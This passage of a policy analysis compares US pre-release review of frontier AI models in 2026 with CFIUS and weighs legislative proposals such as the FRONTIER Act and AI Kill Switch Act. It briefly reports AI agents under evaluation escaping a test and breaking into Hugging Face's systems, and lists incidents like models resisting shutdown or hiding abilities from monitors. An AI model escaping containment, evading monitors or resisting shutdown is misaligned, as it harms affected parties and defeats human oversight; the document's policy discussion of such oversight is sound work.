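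Commerce could therefore try the same thing again, and a court might rule either way. The case also shows that such orders are hard to challenge, because a restriction that lasts 18 days can seriously harm a small company and still end before a judge rules on it. Just Security predicted that courts would quickly stop any attempt to run a permit system under Executive Order 14409 without statutory backing. That may be right for a standing permit system, but it would not necessarily help a company facing a short order under export law.

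### The staged release of GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was still offline, the White House offices of the National Cyber Director and the science adviser asked OpenAI to offer its GPT-5.6 model only to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported the request on June 25 and described it as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

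OpenAI agreed and began a limited preview on June 26. WCCB Charlotte's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* quotes a company statement that this kind of process should not become the "long-term default". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch.

OpenAI had judged that GPT-5.6 fell below the company's own "critical" level for cyber risk. Quartz (2026) also cites reports that CAISI was reviewing the model and that Altman had discussed the launch with the Commerce Secretary. The officials in these accounts come from the Commerce Department and two White House offices, which section 3 gives only a consulting role. The formal process did not exist yet, so the officials who acted were not those the order had assigned.

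The administration gave OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch on July 8, according to an Axios report quoted by the Center for American Progress. The preview had lasted 12 days. Neither account explains what OpenAI had to show in that time, or whether the model changed.

### The August framework

The White House announced on August 3 that it had finished the voluntary framework on time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day officials presented it to those three, Meta, Nvidia and some other companies, but they did not publish it. The known terms come from people who were briefed on them. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports several:

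- A covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and presents a national security risk. Officials have not clearly defined the last two conditions.
- Developers may submit a model for up to 30 days before release, and it should be as close to ready for launch as possible.
- The model stays in a high-security environment during the review, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs.
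- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review.

If these reports are accurate, the framework may cover more than the order does. "National security risk" could include help with biological weapons, whereas the order's benchmark covers only cyber capabilities.

Testing a nearly finished model makes sense because reviewers see roughly what customers will get, but it leaves the developer little time to fix a serious problem without missing its launch date. Nolan suggests that the rule on employees restricts the developer's own staff, in which case the review would also limit internal use of the model. The rule might instead apply mainly to the government employees who handle the model. The logs and secure storage would at least address the Congressional Research Service's concern, raised in July, that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems would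 make those systems a target.

The framework leaves out open-weight models. It expressly does not restrict them once they are public, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The government gives up little with that assurance, but leaving open weights out of pre-release review is a serious omission, because officials cannot recall the weights once they are released.

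Developers of open models disagree about what the exclusion means for them. Some observers told Nolan that these companies could catch up faster with fewer obstacles, but others feared that customers would prefer closed models that appeared to have the government's approval. Chinese developers would be unlikely to submit their models in either case.

### How the review has worked since August

OpenAI's Astra is the clearest known case under the new framework. On September 1, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model to reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity. Altman then confirmed to Axios, in *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), that the administration had reviewed the model. He said the review was voluntary, "but we of course did it", and called the process productive.

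The review's effect is unclear. OpenAI had already delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks under its own safety rules. It also limited the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers. OpenAI's announcement credits these decisions to its internal framework and does not mention the federal review.

Even companies that took part in the August briefing remained unsure how to use the framework. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on September 9, reported that officials had not let them photograph or copy the final text, so they were working largely from memory. Sources told Axios that they did not know how to begin a review, who would carry it out or exactly which models counted. One summarized the official definition of a frontier model as "you know what I mean". Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported in August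 that companies that officials never briefed may be even less likely to take part.

The framework also has no procedure for publicly reporting incidents that happen before a model's release. Some of the most alarming events of 2026 happened during testing, including one in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A review that starts when a model is almost ready for launch would come too late for such an accident.

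On September 29 six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed further voluntary commitments on safety practices at the White House (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The commitments emphasize independent audits and internal controls, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, which concludes that the government is staying with self-regulation. Outside auditors could catch problems that a 30-day review would miss, but the government cannot enforce a moral commitment.

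The August framework was still unpublished on October 13. The unknowns listed in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) include which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

### How the system compares with CFIUS

The government's powers in 2026 came from two places, so the table compares CFIUS with each of them.

| | CFIUS | Voluntary review | June 12 export order |
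|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Section 721, a statute | An executive order that any President can revoke | Export law, on a disputed reading |
| Deadline | 45 days for a first review, up to 120 for a full case | 30 days of access, but no deadline for a decision | No public deadline; it lasted 18 days |
| Evidence | A risk analysis with credible evidence | A classified benchmark | No published standard |
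| Remedy | Conditions, suspension, prohibition or forced sale | None | No access for foreign nationals |
| Appeal | Courts cannot review the President's decision to block a deal | The order creates no enforceable rights | One customer sued, without a known ruling |
| Reporting to Congress | Certificates for cleared deals, threat analyses and annual reports | The order requires none | No public report |

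Section 3, which covers the voluntary review, gives reviewers no power to act if they decide that a model is dangerous and the developer wants to release it anyway. They would have to persuade the company or use another law. CFIUS normally negotiates conditions before a deal closes, but in June the government first issued an order that in practice removed the whole product, then discussed better safeguards.

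The standards of evidence also differ in kind. A benchmark can show what a model can do, but the order does not require officials to analyze who would misuse the model, how much harm would follow, or whether other laws already deal with the problem. Tech Policy Press has asked the government to state, in unclassified form, the standard and the kinds of capability that lead to designation. Officials could do this without revealing the test questions.

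CFIUS has less of an advantage on appeals, although a company gets weeks to argue its case before the President blocks a deal, while Anthropic got 90 minutes. Executive Order 14409 states that it creates no enforceable rights, as such orders routinely do. That clause would stop a developer from suing to enforce the 30-day limit, but not from bringing a suit like Legion's, which relied on the limits of export law.

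The 2026 system has been faster than CFIUS. The restrictions on Fable 5 lasted 18 days and the preview of GPT-5.6 lasted 12, while CFIUS notices that close in the first stage take about 45 days on average. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, and officials had strong reasons to deal quickly with the companies involved.

### Whether voluntary review is licensing in practice

Under a licensing system, a company needs permission before it acts, and the government can punish it for acting without permission. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning policy institute, argues that the government has built the equivalent through a series of steps, none of which would amount to licensing on its own. The restrictions on Anthropic showed every developer what might happen, OpenAI then delayed a launch at the government's request, and officials later told the company to go ahead. Adam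 Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally favors lighter regulation, similarly told Nolan that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime".

The order's text is the best evidence to the contrary. Section 3 bars the use of its authority for mandatory licensing, and it contains no penalty for developers that decline to take part. The August framework also excludes all open-weight models and probably most companies with less advanced systems.

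The critics overstate part of their case. The Center for American Progress calls the export controls a stark contradiction of the order, but the licensing clause covers only section 3, and Commerce acted under a different law. The institute also writes that the administration is punishing companies for refusing its requests. In the public accounts, the June 12 order followed Amazon's report, not a refusal by Anthropic, which says it had been working closely with the government for weeks. (Some critics suspect that the order was retaliation over Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.)

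Developers have welcomed a formal process. On the day of the August meeting, SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) quoted OpenAI's Chris Lehane as saying that a national framework with defined criteria and timelines could be an important step. Anthropic promised the government early access to its models and their safeguards, staff to work beside the evaluators, and computing power for their tests. It also asked for binding regulation applied equally to all frontier developers.

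This support is weak evidence that companies are free to refuse, since Anthropic made its promises on the day the government lifted the export controls. But some of the cooperation began before the threat of export controls, as Anthropic had worked with the government on pre-release testing for nearly two years. A source told Axios that the framework depends on companies wanting to stay in the government's "good graces", and developers that sell to federal agencies would want that even without export controls.

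There is also a good case for letting officials act quickly. If a hosted model has a dangerous flaw, thousands of people could exploit it before a committee could meet. A suspension is reversible, and Congress had given the government no better procedure. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that another administration might have taken similar action against Anthropic's models. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* objects that officials acted after the release, with no formal tests and no agreed threshold for danger, but that is mostly an objection to how they used the power rather than to the power itself.

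For the few companies with the most advanced closed models, the review now works much like licensing. GPT-5.6 is the strongest evidence, because OpenAI held back a broad launch until the administration approved it. Astra is weaker evidence, because OpenAI had its own reasons for delay. Other American developers can still release models without seeking approval.

No leading developer appears to have refused a review so far, and a company that expects another export order on 90 minutes' notice has little reason to be the first. If a developer did refuse and released its model anyway, and Commerce could lawfully respond with such an order, the review would be nearly mandatory in practice. If a court held that hosted access is not an export, the government would have to rely on persuasion, its contracts with the company and any other powers it could find.

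## Proposals for a statutory review before release

In April 2024 Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King sent the leaders of the Senate's AI working group a plan for federal review of frontier models. The Office of Sen. Reed's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* presented it as the first congressional framework to deal only with extreme risks from AI. The full text, which AGORA reproduces, would have imposed duties at three stages:

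- Companies that sold or rented large amounts of computing power for AI would vet their customers, especially foreign ones, and report large purchases.
- Developers would notify the government before they began training a model with more than 10^26 operations. They would also have to build in safeguards and protect the weights from theft.
- Before release, the developer would submit the model for evaluation and obtain a license.

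The evaluators would look only at safeguards against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. Every frontier model would need a license before release, so the framework was stricter than CFIUS, which lets most parties close a deal without filing a notice.

The senators offered Congress four possible overseers. The first was a new interagency body modeled on CFIUS, which would draw on experts from several departments. The others were the Commerce Department, the Energy Department and a new agency. Whichever Congress chose, the senators wanted it to employ AI scientists and engineers and borrow specialists from other agencies.

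### From a committee to an office in Commerce

In December 2024 the four senators, joined by Maggie Hassan, turned the framework into a bill and chose the second option. The U.S. Congress' *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, led by a Senate-confirmed official. The bill's findings give no reason for choosing Commerce over a committee. The senators may have chosen it for its existing staff, since they had noted in the framework that Commerce could use the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the Bureau of Industry and Security, and both have a role in the bill.

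The office would have kept some features of a committee. It would have coordinated its work with eight named bodies, each of which would have had to lend it at least one employee for a year or more. The list included Health and Human Services, which has no permanent seat on CFIUS, but not Treasury or State. A single official would have made the decision, however, and the other agencies would have had no vote.

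The bill dropped the license. It would have required a developer to run an evaluation designed by the office and submit the results with a written notice. The office could then have opened a review of up to 90 days and prohibited deployment if it found "insufficiently mitigated" chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks. The bill did not expressly require the developer to wait for the office's decision, although Commerce could have set timelines by regulation. A developer that released its model before the decision would have taken much the same risk as a company that closes a deal without CFIUS clearance. Knowingly releasing a prohibited model could have led to ten years in prison, and other violations to fines of up to $1 million a day.

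The bill also had a flaw in how it measured danger. Evaluators were to compare what a person could do with each model to what they could do without access to any covered frontier model. That comparison makes sense for the first dangerous model, but when assessing a tenth, evaluators would count as new risk everything that people could already do with the other nine.

The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. A later Senate bill, from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, assigned oversight to the Energy Department instead. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains that this bill also used a threshold of 10^26 operations, and that the Energy Secretary could propose a new definition but only Congress could approve it. Waiting for Congress would probably be too slow, given how fast training methods are improving.

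ControlAI, a group that campaigns for controls on advanced AI, lists an interagency committee like CFIUS as one possible home for a federal AI regulator. It advises against placing the regulator in the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies, because legal limits on how they deal with Americans would make it hard for them to work with American developers. The regulator would license developers and could charge them fees, as the Food and Drug Administration does. ControlAI does not explain how the agencies on such a committee would settle disagreements.

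### A security review agency

The shutdown of Fable 5 in June 2026 prompted a fuller design. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) proposes an independent agency built around CAISI, with fixed terms for its leaders and funding that Congress would protect. Martijn Rasser works at the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group concerned with technology and national security.

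The agency would have 30 days to review each frontier model before release. Outside evaluators would check its results, and it would have to put its findings in writing. For an acute threat, it could carry out an emergency review in 72 hours and issue a temporary order, with a full written decision due within 30 days. The remedy would depend on what it found:

- For a narrow way around the safeguards, the developer would patch the model and monitor it.
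- If the model gave moderate help to people misusing it, the developer would limit access and keep better logs.
- If the model had a high-risk capability and users could bypass its safeguards, the agency would restrict access until the developer had fixed the problem.
- An acute threat to national security would lead to an emergency order and a classified review.

Rasser argues that 72 hours would be enough, although developers spend months probing their own models, because the emergency team would be checking one specific claim against test results from the review before release. This approach would have suited Amazon's report about Fable 5, which described a particular technique. It would work less well for a capability that nobody had thought to test, because the agency would have no earlier results for comparison.

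CAISI would first have to grow substantially. Rasser puts its staff at roughly 30 and its total funding since 2024 at about $30 million. Even so, it has completed more than 40 evaluations.

Rasser distinguishes the evaluator from the power to act on its findings, and wants Congress to create both. Legion LegalTech's suit over the June order relied partly on the major questions doctrine, under which the government needs clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance. A statute would remove doubt about whether Congress had given that permission. The Civitas Institute reaches the same conclusion on separation-of-powers grounds, arguing that a President cannot treat Congress's failure to act as an invitation to act alone.

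Third Way's August 2026 proposal for mandatory vetting has much in common with Rasser's, including a bigger CAISI. They differ mainly on CAISI's independence. Third Way sees an advantage in having testing and export controls in one department, while Rasser worries that the Commerce Secretary can dismiss CAISI's leaders at will.

### A regulator that the industry pays for

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private organization that oversees American brokerage firms. The firms pay for it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises it. A contributor to Lawfare proposed a similar body for AI in April 2026, and Google adopted the idea in June. In July, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* brought it to a much wider audience. Its author, Demis Hassabis, runs Google DeepMind, which the proposed body would regulate.

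The reviewing body would set score thresholds on several benchmarks, and any model above them would count as frontier-class, whether it was American or foreign, open or closed. At first, developers would voluntarily submit models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. The staff would update the tests perhaps every quarter and eventually write secret ones, so that developers could not train for them. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers, a power with no equivalent at CFIUS.

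Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) lists support for Hassabis's proposal from the chief executives of Microsoft, Block and Box. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Sam Altman and Elon Musk also praised it, although Altman has argued for a different model, a US-led international forum that would certify countries and companies.

Scott Bessent, who chairs CFIUS as Treasury Secretary, helped develop a similar plan that would put the SEC in charge instead of Treasury. According to a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal (2026), an independent regulator would report to the SEC and let both Wall Street and Silicon Valley help set safety standards. The White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan in July, but nobody had settled who would pay for the regulator, what it would test or what the SEC would do. The Council on Foreign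 Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* describes a regulator modeled on FINRA as a reasonable choice but says much of the detail is missing.

By September the administration's public position was less clear. Pringle (2026) reports in *If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers* that Bessent said developers must take responsibility for their own models and that the government would not be their "liability shield". President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Bessent's remark is compatible with an industry-funded regulator, since a developer can pass a review and still be liable for harm, but Trump's is harder to reconcile with one.

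FINRA may be a poor precedent for an AI body because it oversees more than 3,000 brokerages, so no single firm can threaten its income. Only a handful of companies would fund an AI body, and each would know which of its models the staff were testing that month. Graham Steele draws a similar lesson from past financial crises in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (2026), accepting a narrow role for self-regulatory bodies but not as a replacement for public oversight. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) defends the plan, pointing out that frontier AI moves much faster than ordinary federal rulemaking. An industry body could also hire engineers faster than a federal department can, and pay them more.

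### The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act

Two bills from July 2026 would give the government emergency powers without requiring it to approve each release.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23 with four colleagues from both parties, as the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) announced. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains how duties would grow with the size of the developer:

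- Any company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations would publish a report on each new model's capabilities and risks, and report serious safety incidents.
- A company that had also earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years would publish a safety framework, follow it and undergo a yearly audit.
- A company with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending would also retain an independent verification organization, a private firm with a federal license, to assess its safety work continuously.

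The verifier would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, but it could not stop a release. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last up to 90 days, and extending it would require a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge the order in court.

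The act would make this the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This provision seems to be a response to the June export order, but a future administration might avoid it by citing a different reason, such as keeping technology from foreigners.

King, in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, praises the act for licensing verifiers instead of writing technical standards into law, because verifiers can change their methods as the models change. The threshold in the U.S. Congress' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is less flexible, since officials could raise it from 10^26 operations but not lower it. The count includes later training as well as the first run, which closes one gap. But dangerous models are taking less computation to train, so a threshold that can only rise will miss more of them.

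Other critics want changes to the act's structure. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the act would override state safeguards and provides no channel for whistleblowers. The group wants federal minimum standards for every covered developer's safety framework. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises another complaint. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the under secretary in charge, whereas the 2024 bill required Senate confirmation and specified the office's staff and expertise. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* record lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

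The U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, is meant to ensure that developers can shut down a model that has slipped out of control. No law guarantees this, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*. The act would require large developers to keep the ability to cut off users, suspend accounts and stop a model completely. It covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a hosted system whose training used more than $100 million of computing power.

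The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps, in proportion to the danger, after a "covered incident". Such incidents include a model resisting shutdown, hiding its abilities from monitors, pursuing goals nobody gave it, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage through conduct its developer or operator did not intend. Defying an order could cost $20 million a day.

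The bill excludes incidents that occur during structured testing. That exception might cover one of the events that most alarmed Congress, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The government could argue that it doesn't, because the bill defines red-teaming, one kind of testing, as taking place in a controlled environment, and another company's servers are not one. It would be better to fix the wording now than to argue over it during an emergency.

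### Anthropic's changing proposals

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, began with one of the strictest designs when he proposed a regulator modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft, in June 2026. Axios describes it as a federal agency that could block a release from its first day. Coin Insider adds that outside auditors would test every model above a computing threshold for cyber and biological dangers, loss of control and the ability to automate AI research.

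Anthropic circulated a milder, confidential bill in Congress, which Politico published in October. The Next Web reported that the bill would have let the government block a model only by proving in court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Outside evaluators would not have needed a license. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one before Congress, and Anthropic promised to rewrite a clause that would have overridden some state laws.

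Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, from November, is stricter still. It calls for compulsory risk assessments and outside testing, evaluators who work inside the laboratories, and government power to block risky training. It also proposes that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. A review before public release would not cover this internal use.

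The leaked bill was a draft law for Congress to negotiate over, while the November essay outlined what Amodei thinks is needed. Even so, a legislator who wanted to know which powers Anthropic would accept could find three different answers in a single year.

### The designs side by side

| | 2024 Senate bill | Rasser's agency | Hassabis's standards body | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
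| Who decides | An under secretary of Commerce | An independent federal agency | An industry-funded body under federal supervision | The Commerce Secretary | The Homeland Security Secretary |
| Trigger | Notice of a planned release | A planned release or an acute threat | A planned release | Evidence of imminent danger, from a verifier or elsewhere | A listed incident |
| Standard | Insufficiently mitigated weapons or cyber risk | A security finding that outsiders have validated | A pass on the body's tests | Imminent catastrophic risk | Proof that the incident occurred |
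| Remedy | Ban on release | Anything from a patch to an emergency order | No access to the US market, once review is compulsory | Suspension or restriction for a limited time | Anything from suspending accounts to shutdown |
| What the public sees | No required publication; Congress gets yearly statistics | Unclassified findings | Not specified for test results | Developers' safety frameworks, model reports and redacted audits | Voluntary shutdown standards; Congress gets a report on each order |
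| Route to court | None stated; appeal to the Commerce Secretary | Judicial review | None stated | Federal district court in Washington, then the D.C. Circuit | D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |

These designs all give the decision to a single decision-maker rather than a committee. The 2024 framework and ControlAI's brief each list a committee as one option, but the detailed plans that followed did not adopt it. That is understandable for a power that officials may need to use within hours. It also gives a developer one official to sue. But it lacks the check that CFIUS gets from requiring two departments to sign each clearance. The AI Kill Switch Act provides a weaker check, because the Homeland Security Secretary must consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence but may ignore their advice.

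The designs also differ over who bears the burden of proof. Hassabis would eventually put it on developers, whose models could not enter the market without passing. *The case for mandatory pre-deployment safety audits*, another LessWrong post, goes further and would delay a release until the developer had produced convincing evidence that it could manage the risk. Rasser and the FRONTIER Act put the burden on the government. The 2024 bill lies in between, because the developer had to run the tests but the government had to find the safeguards insufficient. The burden of proof decides the outcome mainly when the tests are inconclusive, which will often happen with a new kind of capability.

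CFIUS also puts the burden of proof on the government. That seems the fairer rule for a hosted model, because officials can correct a mistake later. Putting the burden on the developer is easier to defend when the weights are open, because officials cannot correct a mistake after release.

The proposals differ less on whether officials should have a choice of remedies. Rasser's agency and the two House bills allow partial restrictions. The only remedy in the 2024 bill was a ban, but the office had to explain its decision and could suggest technical changes, after which the developer could ask for another review. The two sides would probably have negotiated conditions this way, which could have taken up to 90 more days.

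### Objections to compulsory review

The most concrete objection is delay. Under the 2024 bill, a developer that lost its first review, asked for a second and then appealed to the Secretary could have waited about nine months, longer than many frontier models stay at the frontier. Meanwhile, harmless users would go without the model's benefits, including hospitals and utilities that wanted a better model to repair their software. Rasser replies that a 30-day review could run alongside the tests developers already do, and that a delay companies can plan for does less harm than a sudden shutdown. This reply works for a 30-day limit that officials keep, but not for a 90-day limit.

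Critics also expect large developers to benefit. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that any agency with power over releases will probably face industry capture, political pressure and legal uncertainty, as it says the Food and Drug Administration has. Big companies can afford lawyers and full-time compliance staff, while a start-up may run out of money waiting for approval. Supporters of the FRONTIER Act answer that its heaviest duties apply only to the largest companies. That protects small firms from the cost, but then no verifier would examine a small firm's dangerous model.

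Rasser has a stronger answer on regulatory capture. The June shutdown began with a competitor's private report to a cabinet secretary, and officials acted on it privately, without an independent check of the evidence or a public written record. A public agency with conflict-of-interest rules and written findings could hardly do worse. This is a strong argument against the present arrangement, but not against giving the government no power to restrict releases, which Cato would probably prefer.

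Fear of losing ground to China grew in July, when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model that rivals more expensive American ones. David Sacks, who advises the President on technology, blamed America for "tying itself in knots", partly by pushing for government approval of models. If American developers wait a month for every release and Chinese developers do not, customers in other countries may switch to Chinese models and not return.

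Rasser thinks unpredictable shutdowns do more to drive those customers away, and that a respected American certificate could become a selling point. Rasser cites FedRAMP, a federal security approval for cloud services that helped agencies adopt them faster. The comparison is a little generous, because those agencies were buying for the same government that issued the approval, and a bank in Jakarta would not have that reason to trust an American certificate. Hassabis would apply the tests to foreign models too, as the 2024 bill would have. That would level competition in the United States, but not in other countries.

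Developers of open models object that many safety conditions depend on the developer being able to monitor its users and change the model later. A rule that required such control of everyone would effectively ban open weights, even if it were worded neutrally. The 2024 framework tried to avoid this by allowing open release of low-risk models, and Hassabis would exempt every model below the frontier and give open-source developers seats on the board. The FRONTIER Act treats publishing weights as a significant change that requires a new risk assessment, but does not forbid it. These proposals protect most open models but deliberately restrict developers that want to publish one of the world's most capable models.

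Free speech may be the hardest objection to overcome in court. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. American courts are also especially hostile to laws that require government permission to publish. A developer could argue that model weights are information and that requiring a license to publish them is censorship. Legion made a related point against the June order, noting that the law on emergency economic powers excludes "informational materials".

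The government's best reply is that it would be regulating what the software does, not the ideas it expresses. The court in *Junger* accepted that code's practical function matters when judges weigh the government's reasons for controlling it. This reply is stronger for hosted access, which resembles an ordinary commercial service, than for publishing weights and the research that explains them.

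*Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, suggests how Congress could reduce the risk. The Supreme Court required the censor to bear the burden of proof and to get a prompt decision from a judge. Rasser's agency and the FRONTIER Act come closer to those conditions than a license does. Anthropic's leaked bill came closest, because it would have required the government to go to court first. If judges applied *Freedman* to model weights, they could rule out putting the burden of proof on the developer in the cases where safety gives the strongest reason to put it there.

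### One disputed model under three designs

Suppose an American developer finishes a model called Kestrel, which took 2 × 10^26 operations to train. The company has $6 billion in revenue, has spent $12 billion on AI and wants to offer Kestrel as a hosted service on March 1. In the company's own tests, with the safeguards on, the model breaks into 2 of 40 simulated company networks. Government evaluators find a way around the safeguards, and the model then breaks into 12 of 40. The company says it has since blocked that method, but the evaluators doubt the fix will last.

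Under the 2024 bill, the company sends its own result to Commerce, which accepts the notice on March 1 and opens a review. Officials may demand more material, and they learn of the higher score. By May 30 they must decide whether the company has reduced the cyber risk enough. If not, their only option is to prohibit the release. The company strengthens its filters and asks for another review on June 15, but the answer may not come until September 13, by which time its competitors may have released something better.

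Rasser's agency would receive Kestrel on January 30 and finish its review by March 1. Because the government carries the burden of proof, an accredited outside evaluator would repeat the test on the repaired model. If the evaluator got into 9 networks, the safeguards would still be too easy to bypass, so the agency would limit Kestrel to vetted customers until the company fixed them. The company could launch on time, but to a much smaller market. If the evaluator got into only 2, the agency would have little basis for any restriction.

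Under the FRONTIER Act, the company publishes its report and releases Kestrel to everyone on March 1. Its verifier has been studying the company for months and knows about the disputed score. But an emergency order requires an imminent risk of a catastrophe, such as more than $1 billion in damage from one incident. A laboratory result of 12 out of 40 does not show that by itself, so the Secretary probably does nothing. If criminals then start using Kestrel against real hospitals, the Secretary could issue a provisional order on March 10 that would last until April 24, and a final one that could run until July 23.

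The same evidence could keep Kestrel off the market until September, limit it to selected customers in March, or have no effect until somebody attacked a hospital. For a hosted model, limiting it to selected customers looks best, because the developer can earn some money while the argument over the safeguards continues. But if the company had published Kestrel's weights on March 1, the March 10 order would have come nine days too late.

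## Confidential filings and the lack of published decisions

If CFIUS's secrecy rules applied to a model like Kestrel, the public would probably never learn that government evaluators had got past its safeguards, or even that a review had taken place. CFIUS keeps companies' filings confidential, withholds some of its evidence from those companies, and gives the public no reasons for most of its decisions. Each practice needs its own justification. Protecting a company's trade secrets, for example, does not justify withholding evidence from that company.

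### What the law keeps confidential

Section 721 exempts the information that parties file from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request government records, and forbids officials to publish it. Treasury treats even the existence of a filing as confidential, so it will not normally confirm that CFIUS is reviewing a particular deal. The statute has four exceptions:

- Officials may disclose information that is relevant to an administrative or court proceeding.
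- They may give it to Congress, whose members and staff must then follow the same confidentiality rule.
- With the chair's authorization, they may share it with other American government bodies and with allied governments for national security purposes.
- They may disclose it to third parties if the companies consent.

The rule doesn't stop companies from talking about their own cases, as Cerebras did.

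| Information | What the public gets from CFIUS or the President | What the parties get |
|---|---|---|
| Presidential order | The full text | The full text |
| Clearance | Nothing about the individual deal | A letter |
| Reasons for concern | A sentence or two, if the President blocks the deal | A letter with unclassified information |
| Mitigation agreement | Yearly totals and general types of condition | The full text |
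| Threat assessment | Nothing | Unclassified parts at most |
| Penalty | A short summary, usually without the company's name | The notice of penalty |
| General guidance | Regulations, answers to common questions, the risk matrix | The same |

The statute protects what companies file. The committee's own reasoning is not a filing, so CFIUS could probably publish a decision after removing the companies' information and anything classified. In some cases this would leave very little, because the committee's concerns about a deal often depend on what the companies disclosed.

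Under Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021, when ministers make a final order to block a deal or impose conditions on it, they must publish a summary of the order and the reasons for it, although they can leave out sensitive material. CFIUS publishes nothing comparable for the 15 notices from 2025 that it cleared under mitigation agreements.

### How lawyers come to hold the precedents

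CFIUS does not publish its decisions, so lawyers cannot study them as they would a judge's past opinions. They rely instead on their own cases, their colleagues' memories and former officials. Aimen Mir, for example, oversaw the committee's reviews at Treasury and now heads the CFIUS practice at Freshfields.

Only the government has the full record of CFIUS cases. A firm that handled a tenth of the notices filed in 2025 would have seen about 20, but only one or two new mitigation agreements. It would know a lot about how officials ask questions but much less about the conditions they accept for, say, a data center.

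Even specialists sometimes have to guess how a CFIUS case began. In July 2025, the President ordered a Chinese company to sell Jupiter Systems. How the case reached the President was confidential, so A&O Shearman's *Jupiter/Suirui unwind* could say only that the buyer had "likely" never filed with CFIUS.

The lack of published decisions puts newcomers at a disadvantage. Suppose a start-up with 20 employees receives a draft agreement that requires an expensive outside monitor. Its founders can't look up whether CFIUS asked the same of similar companies, so they have little basis for calling the term unusual. An experienced lawyer may remember that officials dropped it in two recent cases. The start-up, which may have only three business days to respond, must either hire such a lawyer or risk accepting a term it could have negotiated away.

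The argument against binding precedent is reasonable, because a hostile investor could study past approvals and design a deal to resemble them, and an investor that seemed harmless one year may look dangerous the next. But CFIUS could publish decisions without being bound by them. The Internal Revenue Service publishes its private rulings after removing details that identify the taxpayer, and other taxpayers may not cite them as precedent. CFIUS would find it harder to hide identities because some industries have only a few companies. For example, a summary about "a California maker of very large AI chips" would identify Cerebras.

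### Ralls and the right to reply

In 2012 Ralls, an American company with two Chinese owners, bought four wind farm projects in Oregon, near airspace that the Navy used for training. It notified CFIUS only after the purchase. President Barack Obama ordered Ralls to sell the projects, and the company sued, partly because the government had not shown it the evidence.

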